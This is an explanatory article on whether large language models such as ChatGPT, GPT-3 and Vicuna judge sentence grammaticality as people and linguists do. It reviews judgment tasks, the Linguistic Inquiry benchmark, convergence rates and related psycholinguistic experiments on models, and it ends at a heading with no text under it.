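# Do Large Language Models Judge Grammaticality as People Do? The Evidence and the Design of Fair Comparisons

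## What is a grammaticality judgment, and how is one obtained from people and from models?

A grammaticality judgment is an answer to whether, or to what degree, a sentence is well formed. Most English speakers will immediately accept *It seems to him that Kim solved the problem* as a sentence of English and reject *He seems to that Kim solved the problem*, though few could name the rule that the second one breaks. Syntacticians, the linguists who study how words combine into sentences, have based their theories largely on such judgments for more than half a century.

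Since 2022 researchers have also asked large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, whether sentences are grammatical. Their results conflict. Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024), in *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, found substantial agreement between ChatGPT and human judges. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, found that ChatGPT and two related models did only slightly better than chance. Both teams tested versions of ChatGPT from February 2023, so a difference between generations of models cannot explain the gap. Much of the gap depends on what counts as a judgment and how researchers obtain one, which linguists were debating long before chatbots existed.

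### Why linguists rely on judgments

A collection of what people say and write, however large, cannot show which sentences are impossible. A sentence may be missing because the grammar excludes it or because nobody has had occasion to use it, and a sentence may be present only because somebody made a mistake. *Judgment Data* (Schütze and Sprouse, 2011), a handbook chapter on method, gives this as the main argument for asking speakers, which lets linguists separate the possible from the impossible among sentences that no one has ever produced. Asking also works for languages that have no written record, and it lets speakers identify their own mistakes.

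Critics reply that judging sentences is artificial because it makes people inspect language as an object. Schütze and Sprouse agree but deny that this disqualifies the data. They compare a judgment to a report of brightness, loudness or pain. Nobody can measure another person's percept, but such reports are systematic enough for psychologists to build theories on. On this view, speakers report a reaction to a sentence but have no access to the mental grammar that helped cause it.

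### Grammaticality and acceptability

For that reason, many linguists think "grammaticality judgment" is a misleading name. Grammaticality is whether a sentence conforms to the rules of a speaker's language. It is a theoretical property, and Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016) state the common view that no one can observe or measure it directly. Acceptability is how good a sentence sounds to a speaker, which depends on grammaticality but also on memory load, plausibility, frequency and style. People asked "Is this grammatical?" are in practice reporting acceptability, and the linguist infers grammaticality from their answers. Linguists still call these answers grammaticality judgments, whether the question used the word "grammatical" or "acceptable".

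Chomsky's 1957 example of a grammatical but nonsensical sentence is *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously*. Nothing can be both colorless and green, ideas do not sleep, and probably no one had used the sentence before. Yet speakers sense a structure in it that they do not find in the same words backwards, *Furiously sleep ideas green colorless*. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) cites the example for the standard lesson that an improbable sentence can be perfectly grammatical. It adds that the sentence was improbable "at least when it was originally coined", a sensible qualification because linguists have quoted it ever since.

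The other sentence is *The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt*. It can be built in two steps from *The rat ate the malt*. Adding a relative clause after *rat* gives *The rat the cat killed ate the malt*, and adding another after *cat* gives the full sentence. English allows a relative clause after a noun, so if the first insertion is grammatical, there is no obvious reason the second should not be. Readers nevertheless lose track of which verb belongs to which noun. Most accounts treat the sentence as grammatical and attribute the difficulty to memory, although Qiu and colleagues note that some linguists have held that it is also ungrammatical. Whether to score someone who rejects it as wrong therefore depends on which theory one accepts.

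In *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments*, Langsford, Stephens and colleagues (2019) tried to measure grammaticality by asking people for it directly. They explained to participants how it differs from acceptability, using Chomsky's sentence about green ideas, and had them rate one block of sentences for acceptability and another for grammaticality. The analysis covered 189 people and coded the answers from 0 to 5. Sentences with two embedded clauses, like the one about the rat, averaged 1.4 for acceptability and 1.8 for grammaticality. Agreement errors of the type *The slogans on the poster is offensive to vegetarians* scored higher for acceptability (2.9) than for grammaticality (2.1).

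The wording therefore had a small effect, in the direction a linguist would hope for. Participants still placed the doubly embedded sentences near the bottom of the scale, and they even gave higher grammaticality ratings (2.2) to versions from which the experimenters had deleted a necessary verb phrase. A statistical test compared how the two kinds of rating ranked the sentence types, and it could not rule out that both reflected a single sense of well-formedness. This null result from fifteen sentence types does not prove that only one such sense exists, but it suggests that using the word "grammatical" in a question is not enough to make ordinary speakers judge sentences as a grammarian would.

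### Four ways of asking people

Experimenters try to keep participants from judging a sentence by school rules, by whether it is true, or by whether they can understand it. *What did he wanted?*, for example, is ungrammatical but easy to understand. According to Schütze and Sprouse, experimenters commonly ask participants to imagine a friend saying the sentence and to judge whether the friend would sound like a native speaker. The methods differ mainly in the form of the answer.

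In a **yes/no task**, the participant sees one sentence and puts it in one of two categories. Dentella and colleagues asked people "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" and had them press one key for correct and another for incorrect. They included strings such as *Red is new door the* to check that participants were paying attention. The task is quick to run, but nobody knows whether all speakers draw the line between yes and no in the same place, or whether any speaker's line matches the actual boundary between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

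**Rating on a 7-point scale.** The participant rates a sentence such as *Ginny remembered to have bought the beer* with a whole number from 1 (least acceptable) to 7 (most acceptable). This scale, often called a Likert scale, allows intermediate ratings and lets researchers measure how much sentences differ in acceptability. But some people use only the top of the scale, and others stay near the middle. Researchers usually correct for this by converting each rating into a z-score. They subtract the participant's average rating and divide by the standard deviation of that participant's ratings.

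In **magnitude estimation**, the experimenter assigns a fixed value to a reference sentence, such as 100 for *Who said my brother was kept tabs on by the FBI?* A participant who finds *He seems to that Kim solved the problem* half as good answers 50, and a sentence twice as good as the reference gets 200. The method comes from the psychology of perception and was expected to give finer measurements than a 7-point scale, but this expectation has not held up well. Schütze and Sprouse report experiments in which participants could not make true ratio comparisons between sentences, perhaps because there is no such thing as zero acceptability, and instead used a few round numbers.

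In a **forced-choice** task, the participant sees *It seems to him that Kim solved the problem* and *He seems to that Kim solved the problem* together and picks the more acceptable one. This is the most direct way to find out whether two sentences differ in acceptability, but it doesn't show whether both are good, both are bad, or only one is good. Researchers can gauge the size of the difference only indirectly, from the share of people who choose each sentence.

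The tasks also differ in how many people they need. Schütze and Sprouse summarise an analysis of 48 contrasts from a syntax textbook, in which each participant gave one judgment per sentence type. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in 95% of the contrasts, forced choice needed 11 participants and magnitude estimation needed 35. Subtle effects need larger samples. An experimenter using magnitude estimation would want at least 78 people to detect that doubly embedded sentences improve when they lose a verb phrase. Sprouse and Almeida (2017), in *Design sensitivity and statistical power in acceptability judgment experiments*, later ran simulations for all four tasks, with 50 real contrasts of different sizes and samples of 5 to 100 participants, so that researchers could work out in advance which differences a planned experiment was likely to miss because its sample was too small.

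### Do laypeople agree with linguists?

Most syntax articles rely on informal judgments, typically the linguist's own and perhaps those of a few colleagues. Critics worried that knowing what a theory predicts would bias people's judgments in its favor. Defenders answered that experts are better at ignoring odd vocabulary and implausible scenarios. Both sides based their arguments on small, non-random sets of examples.

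Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, estimated how often the two methods disagree. They drew 150 contrasts at random from English examples published between 2001 and 2010 in *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal of theoretical syntax. Each contrast paired a sentence type marked in the journal as bad or doubtful with a closely matched type that counted as better. Two contrasts were duplicates, which left 148. (An earlier manuscript, which gives the detailed counts, has 149.) Each sentence type had eight versions with different words, so that a single odd word could not determine the result. The 936 participants were recruited online and split equally among 7-point rating, magnitude estimation and forced choice.

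The authors measured the convergence rate, the share of contrasts on which a group of judges prefers the sentence that linguists call better. It ranged from 85% to 99%, depending on the task and the strictness of the statistical test. Their best estimate was 95%, with a margin of error of a little over five percentage points. That estimate comes from forced choice, which they preferred because it is sensitive and because syntacticians themselves usually work by comparing two sentences.

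Linguists and laypeople disagreed on a few sentences. One article had marked *There is likely a man to appear* as bad and *There is likely to appear a man* as good, but laypeople had the opposite preference in all three tasks. They showed no reliable preference in any task between *What did you give to whom?* and *To whom did you give what?*, though the journal had marked the second as bad. Sprouse and colleagues do not say who was right. The linguists may have erred, or the participants may have misread sentences that need a particular intonation. Agreement would not prove both groups correct either, since the same distraction could mislead them.

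The 95% figure also measures preferences within pairs, so it does not mean that laypeople would label 95% of single sentences as the journal did. The cut-off on the rating scale that best separated the journal's good sentences from its bad ones still put about 10% on the wrong side. The researchers suspect that some of this reflects differences in how linguists assign asterisks, which mark bad sentences. Even so, people agree with the journal somewhat less when a single cut-off is applied to all the sentences than when sentences are compared in pairs, and this matters when a model is judged by such a cut-off.

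Agreement between groups would mean little if each person's judgments changed from one occasion to the next. Langsford, Perfors and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures*, using one sentence pair from each of the 150 sources in the *Linguistic Inquiry* sample. Some participants judged the same items twice in one session, with an unrelated visual puzzle in between, and a new group judged them once. The tasks included magnitude estimation, forced choice and a 5-point rating scale, but not yes/no questions, so the results don't establish the reliability of the yes/no task that Dentella and colleagues used.

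All the measures were highly reliable. Ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with those Sprouse and colleagues had collected, where 1 is a perfect match. The team also checked whether a significance test gave the same conclusion for each pair on both occasions. With the same people, the conclusion changed for 11 of the 150 pairs using ratings and 13 using forced choice. With new people, it changed for 17 and 15 pairs, respectively. In the full sample, every change was between a clear preference and none, and no preference switched from one sentence to the other.

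In 14 pairs, however, people making a forced choice preferred the sentence that linguists had marked as worse. No other measure produced this reversal in more than two pairs. In one of the 14, people chose *There are leaves green* over *There are leaves burnt*, probably because "green" goes so naturally with "leaves". When only one pair tests each contrast, an effect of word choice can be mistaken for an effect of grammar. The eight versions in the 2013 study guard against this.

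The 2013 materials became the usual benchmark for several reasons. The contrasts were sampled randomly, so nobody picked them to favor or disadvantage a particular judge. They cover a wide range of constructions, and the sentences come with linguists' verdicts and the answers of several hundred laypeople in three tasks. Because the sentences and raw results are online, a team with a new language model needs to collect only the model's answers, as Qiu and colleagues did with the set's 2,355 distinct sentences. FORRT's replication atlas, a catalogue of repeated studies, lists one replication of the human result, by Mahowald and colleagues in 2016, and records it as successful.

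The set is a narrow sample of human language. It covers American English and leaves out judgments about what a sentence means or whom a pronoun refers to. Simple acceptability judgments make up only about 48% of the English data in the journal. Published judgments in other languages may be less reliable. Linzen and Oseki (2018), in *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages*, collected published Hebrew and Japanese contrasts that they found questionable, and about half failed to replicate with ordinary speakers. Because they chose doubtful cases, their result doesn't estimate the failure rate in either literature as a whole, but it is a reason not to assume the 95% figure holds for languages where nobody has checked.

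### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After *The moon*, for example, *emerges* might receive a small probability and *the* a far smaller one. To produce text, the program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the string and repeats the calculation.

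The same numbers give a probability for a whole sentence, its string probability. One multiplies the probability of each token given those before it:

P(sentence) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Here t₁ is the first token, tₙ is the last, and the vertical bar means "given". Because the products become tiny, researchers usually work with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability. Less expected words and sentences have higher surprisal. If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the string has a probability of 1/64, and its surprisal with base-2 logarithms is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. Adding a token cannot raise the probability, so long sentences tend to have low probabilities even when they are well formed.

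A base model, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, has learned only to predict text. A chat model is a base model that its developer has trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. This training can use examples that people have written or rated highly, and also reinforcement learning from human feedback (used for ChatGPT), which adjusts the model towards the kinds of answer that people prefer. A chat model still computes probabilities for the next token, but they reflect this further training as well as the text it first learned from.

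### Asking a model and comparing probabilities

One way to get a judgment from a model is to ask it a question about a sentence, as one would ask a person, and read the reply. Researchers call this metalinguistic prompting. Any of the four tasks used with people can be given this way. Dentella and colleagues asked their models the same yes/no question that they asked people, and Qiu and colleagues had ChatGPT do magnitude estimation, 7-point rating and forced choice.

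Researchers can instead compare the probabilities a model assigns to strings, without asking it anything. If the model assigns a higher probability to the well-formed sentence in a pair, they count that as a preference for it. Researchers dispute which of the two methods is fairer, partly because answering a question about grammar requires more than knowing the grammar. Hu and colleagues point out that a model whose training had never included the word "grammatical" could not answer, however well it had learned the structure of English.

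Comparing probabilities makes sense only if the sentences are otherwise alike, since length, rare words and unlikely content all lower a probability. Researchers therefore use minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ only in the grammatical feature under test, one well formed and one not, such as *The moon emerges* and *\*The moon emerge*. Hu and colleagues give a stricter definition. The ungrammatical string must be a likely failed attempt to express the same message as the grammatical one, and the two must differ by a single error. *\*A moons emerges* does not form a minimal pair with *The moon emerges* because they differ by more than one error.

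A toy example from Hu and colleagues shows how much surprisal depends on the message. They combined *the* or *a* with *moon* or *moons* and *emerge* or *emerges*, which gives eight strings, three of them grammatical. GPT-2 assigned a higher surprisal to the grammatical *The moons emerge* than to the ungrammatical *\*The moon emerge*. On Hu and colleagues' account, this need not mean that the model had failed to learn agreement, because people on Earth write about one moon far more often than about several, and a likely message can outweigh a grammatical error. Yet these two strings differ by a single change, and the paper's count of seven minimal pairs among the eight strings has to include them. *\*The moon emerge* could be a slip for either *The moon emerges* or *The moons emerge*, but only the first is about one moon, so a minimal pair can still compare two different messages.

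## What did the first psychological experiments on GPT models test?

Two early studies often come up in discussions of how language models judge grammar, and Qiu and colleagues cite both as background. Neither asked models to judge whether sentences were acceptable. One gave GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, problems about choice, probability and cause. The other gave ChatGPT and a smaller chat model experiments on how people use and understand language. Both are still relevant because they show how to run experiments designed for people on language models, and one suggests why a model might rate a bad sentence too highly.

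### GPT-3 as a participant

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2023) proposed treating the model as a participant in a psychological experiment. Benchmarks usually just count correct answers, whereas psychologists design many experiments to distinguish between different ways of reaching an answer. The experiments covered decision-making, information search, deliberation and causal reasoning. For most of them, Binz and Schulz used the largest version of GPT-3 and set its temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to 0. At that setting the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same reply.

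Binz and Schulz began with twelve short written problems, or vignettes, from the psychological literature. One describes Linda as outspoken, bright and politically active, and the task is to say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. The second option cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People commonly choose it anyway, and so did GPT-3. Binz and Schulz counted a reply as human-like if it was either correct or a mistake that people commonly make. Where a problem offered only the correct answer and the common mistake, they added a third option that was neither. All twelve replies were human-like by this standard, and six were correct.

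The standard for a human-like answer is lenient, as Wason's card selection task shows. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the participant must say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The correct answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could. Most people choose A and 4. GPT-3 chose A and 7, which still counted as human-like because it was correct. Its score of twelve out of twelve therefore means only that a person might have given each answer, even if most people would answer differently.

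GPT-3's correct answer also depended on the order of the cards. When the researchers listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K. Both times it picked the vowel and the last card listed, so it may never have worked out the logic, though two replies are too few to establish what it did instead. Other small changes had similar effects. In one vignette, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue, and GPT-3 gave roughly the right probability that a cab in an accident was blue. When asked how likely it was that the cab was black, it answered 20%, the rate at which the vignette's witness misidentifies colors.

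Many of the vignettes come from famous experiments, so they, or something close to them, were probably in GPT-3's training data. In their preprint, Binz and Schulz (2022) concluded that, judging by the vignettes alone, GPT-3 could not pass as a human in a psychology experiment. Similar doubts apply to example sentences from well-known linguistics articles, which may appear in a model's training data along with the author's judgments.

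To reduce the role of memory, the researchers turned to tasks whose text a program could generate afresh. The results were mixed:

- **Decision-making.** Given more than 13,000 choices between gambles, GPT-3 did better than chance but not quite as well as people. It showed three of six biases known from human choices, including a preference for guaranteed outcomes over risky ones with slightly higher expected values.
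- **Information search.** In a game with two options that paid out unpredictable rewards, GPT-3 did better than people overall. But people deliberately try the less familiar option more often when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, and GPT-3 did not.
- **Deliberation.** In another game, a spaceship usually flew to the planet the player had selected but sometimes went to the other one. After finding treasure on the wrong planet, GPT-3 became less likely to select the same spaceship again. That is sensible, because the other spaceship usually goes to the planet with the treasure, and it suggests that GPT-3 took account of how the spaceships behaved.
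- **Causal reasoning.** GPT-3 read about substances in wine casks and had to predict how often one would be present after someone had added another. It made the same predictions whether the added substance was a cause of the other or merely an effect of the same cause. People distinguish the two cases.

Binz and Schulz also reworded three of these tasks. GPT-3 did significantly better than chance on ten of twelve versions of the gambling prompt. Replacing the casino in the two-option game with investment funds left the underlying problem unchanged but made GPT-3 favor the option it had already seen more often, at least with the original labels for the choices. Generating new items therefore guards against memorised answers, but results can still depend on the wording of the prompt, and an experimenter who uses only one prompt cannot tell how much they do.

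### Language use in ChatGPT and Vicuna

Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, came closer to testing grammar. They preregistered twelve experiments, recording their materials and planned analyses before collecting data, on topics ranging from the sounds of words to conversation. They tested versions of ChatGPT from December 2022 to February 2023. A 2024 revision added Vicuna, an open-source model with 13 billion parameters that its developers had trained on conversations between people and ChatGPT. Each experiment was run 1,000 times, each time in a new session with a model.

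ChatGPT showed the human pattern in ten experiments and Vicuna in seven. For example, both models guessed that a made-up word referred to a round shape more often when the word was like *maluma* than when it was like *takete*. Both were also more likely to associate *post* with work after reading that a man had accepted a post in an accountancy firm. The tasks included completing sentences, supplying words and answering questions about meaning.

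In this count, a model "showed the human pattern" if it had a statistically significant effect in the same direction as people, whatever the size. The count can therefore understate or overstate how closely a model resembles people. For example, people tend to choose *math* over *mathematics* more often when the sentence has already made the meaning predictable. ChatGPT chose the shorter word in 26% of predictable contexts and 20% of neutral ones. That difference was not significant, so the experiment counted as a failure. Yet when Cai and colleagues compared ChatGPT directly with people, the sizes of their effects did not differ significantly. In other experiments, ChatGPT counted as human-like even though its effect was much larger than the human one.

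The difference between ChatGPT's score of ten and Vicuna's seven can't be attributed to the models alone either, because the tests also differed. ChatGPT answered many items in each session, as a human participant would, whereas Vicuna answered only one, and some of the sentences were different. Cai and colleagues attribute Vicuna's lower score to its smaller size and different training, but they did not vary these separately.

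### The two experiments on syntax

The first experiment tested structural priming, the tendency to reuse a sentence structure just encountered. English allows both *The patient showed his hand to the nurse* and *The patient showed the nurse his hand*. To prime the first structure, the researchers had the model complete a fragment such as *The racing driver gave the torn overall …*, which favours an ending like *to his mechanic*. The fragment *The racing driver gave the helpful mechanic …* favours the second structure, with an ending like *a wrench*. The model then completed *The patient showed …*, which could take either structure. There were 32 such pairs of fragments.

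ChatGPT used the structure with *to* in 71% of its completions after it had just used that structure, and in 58% after it had used the other one. For Vicuna the figures were 81% and 51%. As in people, the effect was stronger when both fragments had the same verb. Cai and colleagues argue that a model could hardly behave like this without representing something larger than single tokens. They leave open whether it represents a syntactic structure or an order of roles, such as the thing shown coming before the person who sees it.

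Priming is evidence about how a model tends to produce sentences, but it has little to do with how the model judges them. Because both structures are grammatical, a model could show priming and still fail to distinguish either structure from an ungrammatical one.

The second experiment used ambiguous sentences such as *The hunter killed the dangerous poacher with a rifle*, in which either man might have the rifle. An earlier sentence introduced a hunter and either one poacher or two. With two, readers have more reason to take *with a rifle* as identifying which poacher the hunter killed, and earlier experiments had found that people use such context. The researchers then asked either "Did the hunter use a rifle?" or "Did the dangerous poacher have a rifle?"

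ChatGPT answered that the poacher had the rifle 6% of the time, whether the story had one poacher or two. Vicuna did so 36% of the time with one poacher and 37% with two, a difference that was not significant. When the researchers left out one item that had appeared as an example in earlier work, Vicuna's difference became significant but was still only about two percentage points. The ChatGPT result may partly reflect the materials, since the word *dangerous* already singles out one of two poachers, which makes the rifle less necessary for identifying him. The researchers removed the adjective for Vicuna but still found no clear effect of context.

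The wording of the question mattered far more than the story. Vicuna's answers implied that the poacher had the rifle 72% of the time when the question was about the poacher, but only 3% when it was about the hunter, because it mostly answered "yes" to both questions. Cai and colleagues suggest that it may have kept both readings or may simply have been biased towards answering "yes". The 37% average hides this pattern. The same problem can arise when a researcher asks whether a sentence is grammatical and every question invites a "yes".

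### Silent repair

One of the experiments on meaning is more directly relevant to grammaticality judgments. It used sentences like *The mother gave the candle the daughter*, which literally means that the candle receives the daughter. Most readers will suspect that the writer left out *to* and meant *The mother gave the candle to the daughter*. Cai and colleagues asked "Did the daughter receive something/someone?" and counted a "yes" as a nonliteral reading, in which the reader has mentally corrected the sentence.

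People make this repair more often for *The mother gave the candle the daughter* than for *The mother gave the daughter to the candle*. A common explanation is that they consider, perhaps unconsciously, how the error could have arisen. The first sentence could result from leaving out one word, while the second would require accidentally inserting the specific word *to*, which is much less likely.

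ChatGPT showed the same preference, interpreting 92% of sentences like the first nonliterally and 56% of sentences like the second. Vicuna's figures were 54% and 47%, which did not differ significantly. A bias towards "yes" could inflate the number of repairs when the question takes this form, but it would not by itself explain why ChatGPT repaired one structure so much more than the other. ChatGPT also interpreted implausible sentences nonliterally more often than people did, 74% of the time against 45% in the earlier human experiment.

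ChatGPT also missed most factual errors. The researchers told the models to answer "wrong" if a question contained a mistake, then asked questions such as which comic strip features Snoopy, "a black and white cat", when Snoopy is a dog. ChatGPT reported an error in only 13% of questions where the wrong word was closely related to the correct one, like *cat*, and in 17% where it was more distantly related, like *mouse*. Cai and colleagues note that both models caught far fewer of these errors than people do.

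In an acceptability judgment task, a reader who repairs a sentence may rate the repaired version instead of the original. If a model treats *He seems to that Kim solved the problem* as a slip for *It seems to him that Kim solved the problem*, it may rate the bad sentence too highly. Qiu and colleagues later suggested that this might be why ChatGPT rated ungrammatical sentences higher than people did in magnitude estimation.

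The explanation is plausible but goes beyond what the experiment measured. *The mother gave the candle the daughter* has the same structure as *The mother gave the daughter the candle*, so it is grammatical but describes an unlikely event. The experiment also recorded how ChatGPT interpreted sentences, not how it rated them. A direct test would have the model paraphrase and rate the same ungrammatical sentences, to see whether it gives higher ratings to the ones it repairs.

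Qiu and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the twelve experiments, again preregistered their plans and ran each item many times. But they put only one test sentence in each session, partly because ChatGPT had sometimes stopped following its instructions in earlier projects. Cai and colleagues had observed a related problem. When they told ChatGPT that it was talking to a British or an American speaker, this affected how it interpreted words like *bonnet* less and less as the session went on, which had not happened in human experiments. To measure grammatical judgment, however, Qiu and colleagues had to turn to the *Linguistic Inquiry* contrasts.

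## How closely do ChatGPT's ratings follow those of laypeople and linguists?

In a study published in a journal in 2025, Qiu and colleagues gave the 13 February 2023 version of ChatGPT the same 2,355 sentences and three tasks that Sprouse and colleagues had given to people: magnitude estimation, 7-point rating and forced choice. ChatGPT's ratings followed laypeople's fairly closely, and it agreed with linguists on roughly nine contrasts in ten. But when it had to choose between two similar sentences, it sometimes strongly preferred the one that nearly everyone rejected.

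### How the experiments worked

For each item, a script opened 50 fresh sessions. In each session, it prompted ChatGPT to act as a linguist and judge one test sentence, or one pair in the forced-choice task. Each rating task had 2,368 items, because the original materials contain 13 repetitions. This produced about 118,000 ratings per task. In magnitude estimation, ChatGPT also received six practice sentences of varying quality before the test sentence.

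The forced-choice task had 1,184 sentence pairs, eight for each of the 148 contrasts. The better sentence was on top in half of the pairs. The instructions allowed only "sentence 1" or "sentence 2" as an answer. In about 1% of the 59,200 replies, ChatGPT gave another answer, such as that both sentences were equally grammatical, and the researchers excluded these replies.

The people in the 2013 study answered as ordinary speakers and judged 50 items each, so ChatGPT's task differed slightly from theirs.

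### Ratings of single sentences

The researchers converted all the ratings to z-scores, averaged them for each sentence, and compared ChatGPT's averages with people's. The correlation was 0.69 for magnitude estimation and 0.72 for the 7-point scale. Psychologists commonly call a correlation above 0.5 strong. But squaring 0.72 gives 0.52, so ChatGPT's averages account for only about half of the variation in people's averages.

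On the 7-point scale, ChatGPT separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones by as much as people did. The average z-scores were about 0.56 for grammatical sentences and −0.56 for ungrammatical ones, both for ChatGPT and for people. In magnitude estimation, ChatGPT on average rated grammatical sentences lower than people did (0.46 versus 0.53) and ungrammatical ones higher (−0.45 versus −0.53). Qiu and colleagues therefore describe ChatGPT as more "conservative" in this task.

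These two differences amount to one. Z-scores average out to zero, and half of the sentences were on the better side of a contrast, so if the average for one half moves towards zero, the average for the other must too. The difference suggests that more of the variation in ChatGPT's magnitude estimates came from something other than the contrast between good and bad sentences. It doesn't show that ChatGPT used a narrower range of numbers, since converting to z-scores largely removes differences in range.

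Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that magnitude estimation has no upper limit, which leaves more room for individual styles of answering, although the z-scores should already have corrected for much of this. The second is that ChatGPT silently repairs bad sentences, which would raise its ratings of them. But that should also happen on the 7-point scale, where ChatGPT and people did not differ. The researchers suggest that repair may be easier to see when there are more possible answers. They did not test this, and the effect is small enough that it may not need a special explanation.

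### Choosing between two sentences

In the forced-choice task, ChatGPT picked the sentence that linguists prefer 88% of the time, and people picked it 89% of the time. Across the sentence pairs, however, the correlation between how often ChatGPT picked that sentence and how often people did was only 0.39.

Two judges' ratings can correlate highly even if the judges prefer different sentences within each pair, because they only have to rank the sentences in a similar order across the whole collection. Suppose people give *They knew and we saw that Mark would skip work* a 7 and the same sentence without *that* a 6. They give *Who the hell asked who out?* a 3 and *Who asked who the hell out?* a 2. ChatGPT gives the four sentences 6, 7, 2 and 3. The correlation between these invented ratings is 0.88, because both judges rate the sentences about Mark well above the ones with *the hell*. But if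 they had to choose the better sentence in each pair, they would disagree both times.

People chose the first version of each of these pairs more than 90% of the time, while ChatGPT chose the second more than 90% of the time. The same thing happened with *A surfer cuter than my husband came along the beach*, which people preferred to *A cuter surfer than my husband came along the beach*. ChatGPT even preferred *The teacher spoke together after class* to *The teacher and principal spoke together after class*, although speaking together requires more than one person. Qiu and colleagues looked for a feature that these cases shared but found none.

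Such disagreements matter more for some pairs than for others. The sentence about Mark is fairly natural with or without *that*, but a judge who finds both versions good must still choose one. Forced choice records a slight but consistent preference in the same way as a strong one.

The correlation is also low because most of the scores were close together, and a few extreme disagreements can then lower it a lot. ChatGPT picked the linguists' sentence more often than people did in 457 pairs, less often in 168, and equally often in the remaining 559.

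Those few pairs also explain why people were slightly more accurate overall, even though a statistical model that allowed for differences between pairs put ChatGPT ahead. ChatGPT was usually a little more accurate than people, but it was occasionally completely wrong, which lowered its overall accuracy. The model's estimates imply that, on a typical pair, ChatGPT would pick the linguists' sentence almost every time and people would pick it about 96% of the time.

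### Agreement with linguists

To compare ChatGPT with linguists, Qiu and colleagues calculated the convergence rate, as Sprouse and colleagues had done for laypeople. They first checked whether ChatGPT's average rating was higher for the sentence type that linguists call better, and then whether the difference passed each of four statistical tests. They also reran the tests on the 2013 human data.

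| Task | Correlation of ChatGPT with laypeople | ChatGPT and linguists, averages only | ChatGPT and linguists, statistical tests | Laypeople and linguists, statistical tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude estimation | 0.69 | 94% | 73–91% | 86–92% |
| 7-point rating | 0.72 | 95% | 75–95% | 87–93% |
| Forced choice | 0.39 | 90% | 88–89% | 91–94% |

Qiu and colleagues' single best estimate is that ChatGPT agrees with linguists on 89% of the contrasts (131 of 148), and that laypeople do on 91% (135). Both figures come from the forced-choice task and a mixed-effects model, a test that allows for differences between the eight versions of each contrast. Sprouse and colleagues' 95% came from the same task and type of test, but Qiu and colleagues got 91% when they repeated the analysis with newer software.

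ChatGPT can appear a little better than laypeople or clearly worse, depending on how one analyses the same answers. With the same kind of mixed-effects model, ChatGPT's convergence rate was 73% in magnitude estimation and 75% on the 7-point scale, while laypeople reached 86% and 87%. With a simpler test on the 7-point ratings, ChatGPT reached 95% and laypeople 93%. The mixed-effects model is stricter because it in effect tests whether a preference would hold for new sentences of the same type.

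A convergence rate also doesn't distinguish contrasts on which a judge has no clear preference from those on which the judge clearly disagrees with linguists. ChatGPT clearly disagreed with linguists more often than laypeople did. In the forced-choice task, it had a statistically significant preference for the supposedly worse sentence in 10 contrasts, compared with 3 for laypeople. In each of the rating tasks, the count was 7 for ChatGPT and 2 for laypeople. Some of these preferences may be slight, since about 400 answers per contrast are enough to make a small preference statistically significant.

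### Vicuna and machine-translated sentences

A companion study, *Evaluating Grammatical Well-Formedness in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Duan and Cai, 2024), compared a later version of ChatGPT, from June 2023, with Vicuna. It used 2,469 sentences from Lau and colleagues instead of the journal contrasts. Lau and colleagues had taken 500 sentences from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British speech and writing, and machine-translated them into another language and back. The sentence *This essential motion cannot take place except in a liquid medium* came back from Japanese as *This exercise is essential cannot take place except for the liquid medium*. Sentences translated through Norwegian or Spanish were usually better formed than those translated through Japanese or Chinese.

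The models judged how natural each sentence was, as people had done for Lau and colleagues. ChatGPT's ratings had a correlation with people's of 0.83 when the choice was "natural" or "unnatural", 0.84 on a four-point scale, and 0.81 on a scale from 1 to 100, for which the researchers used only 248 of the sentences. Vicuna's correlations were 0.66, 0.49 and 0.72, respectively.

ChatGPT's correlations are higher than the 0.72 for the journal sentences, but this doesn't mean that the later version was better at judging grammar. Bad machine translation often damages a sentence in several places, and sometimes its meaning too, whereas linguists' examples tend to differ in one subtle respect. A judge who would struggle with the journal sentences could therefore still tell a garbled sentence from an intact one.

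Vicuna's results depended heavily on the rating scale. On the four-point scale, it rated almost everything at about 3, "somewhat natural", including the sentences translated into Japanese and back, which people rated at about 2. On the scale from 1 to 100, it ranked the groups of sentences much as people did. Qiu and colleagues attribute the greater variation in its ratings to the smaller number of sentences. A smaller sample could make the averages less stable, but it would not by itself bring them closer to people's. Vicuna may have defaulted to "somewhat natural" on the four-point scale, while the longer scale had no similar label to fall back on. If so, its correlation of 0.49 reflects the answer options as well as its ability to tell the sentences apart.

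Both models rated the original English sentences lower than people did on the two graded scales. On the 100-point scale, the average rating was 87 from people, about 77 from ChatGPT and about 75 from Vicuna. A model can therefore rank sentences much as people do and still give good sentences lower scores than people give them.

### Newer models and the forced-choice task

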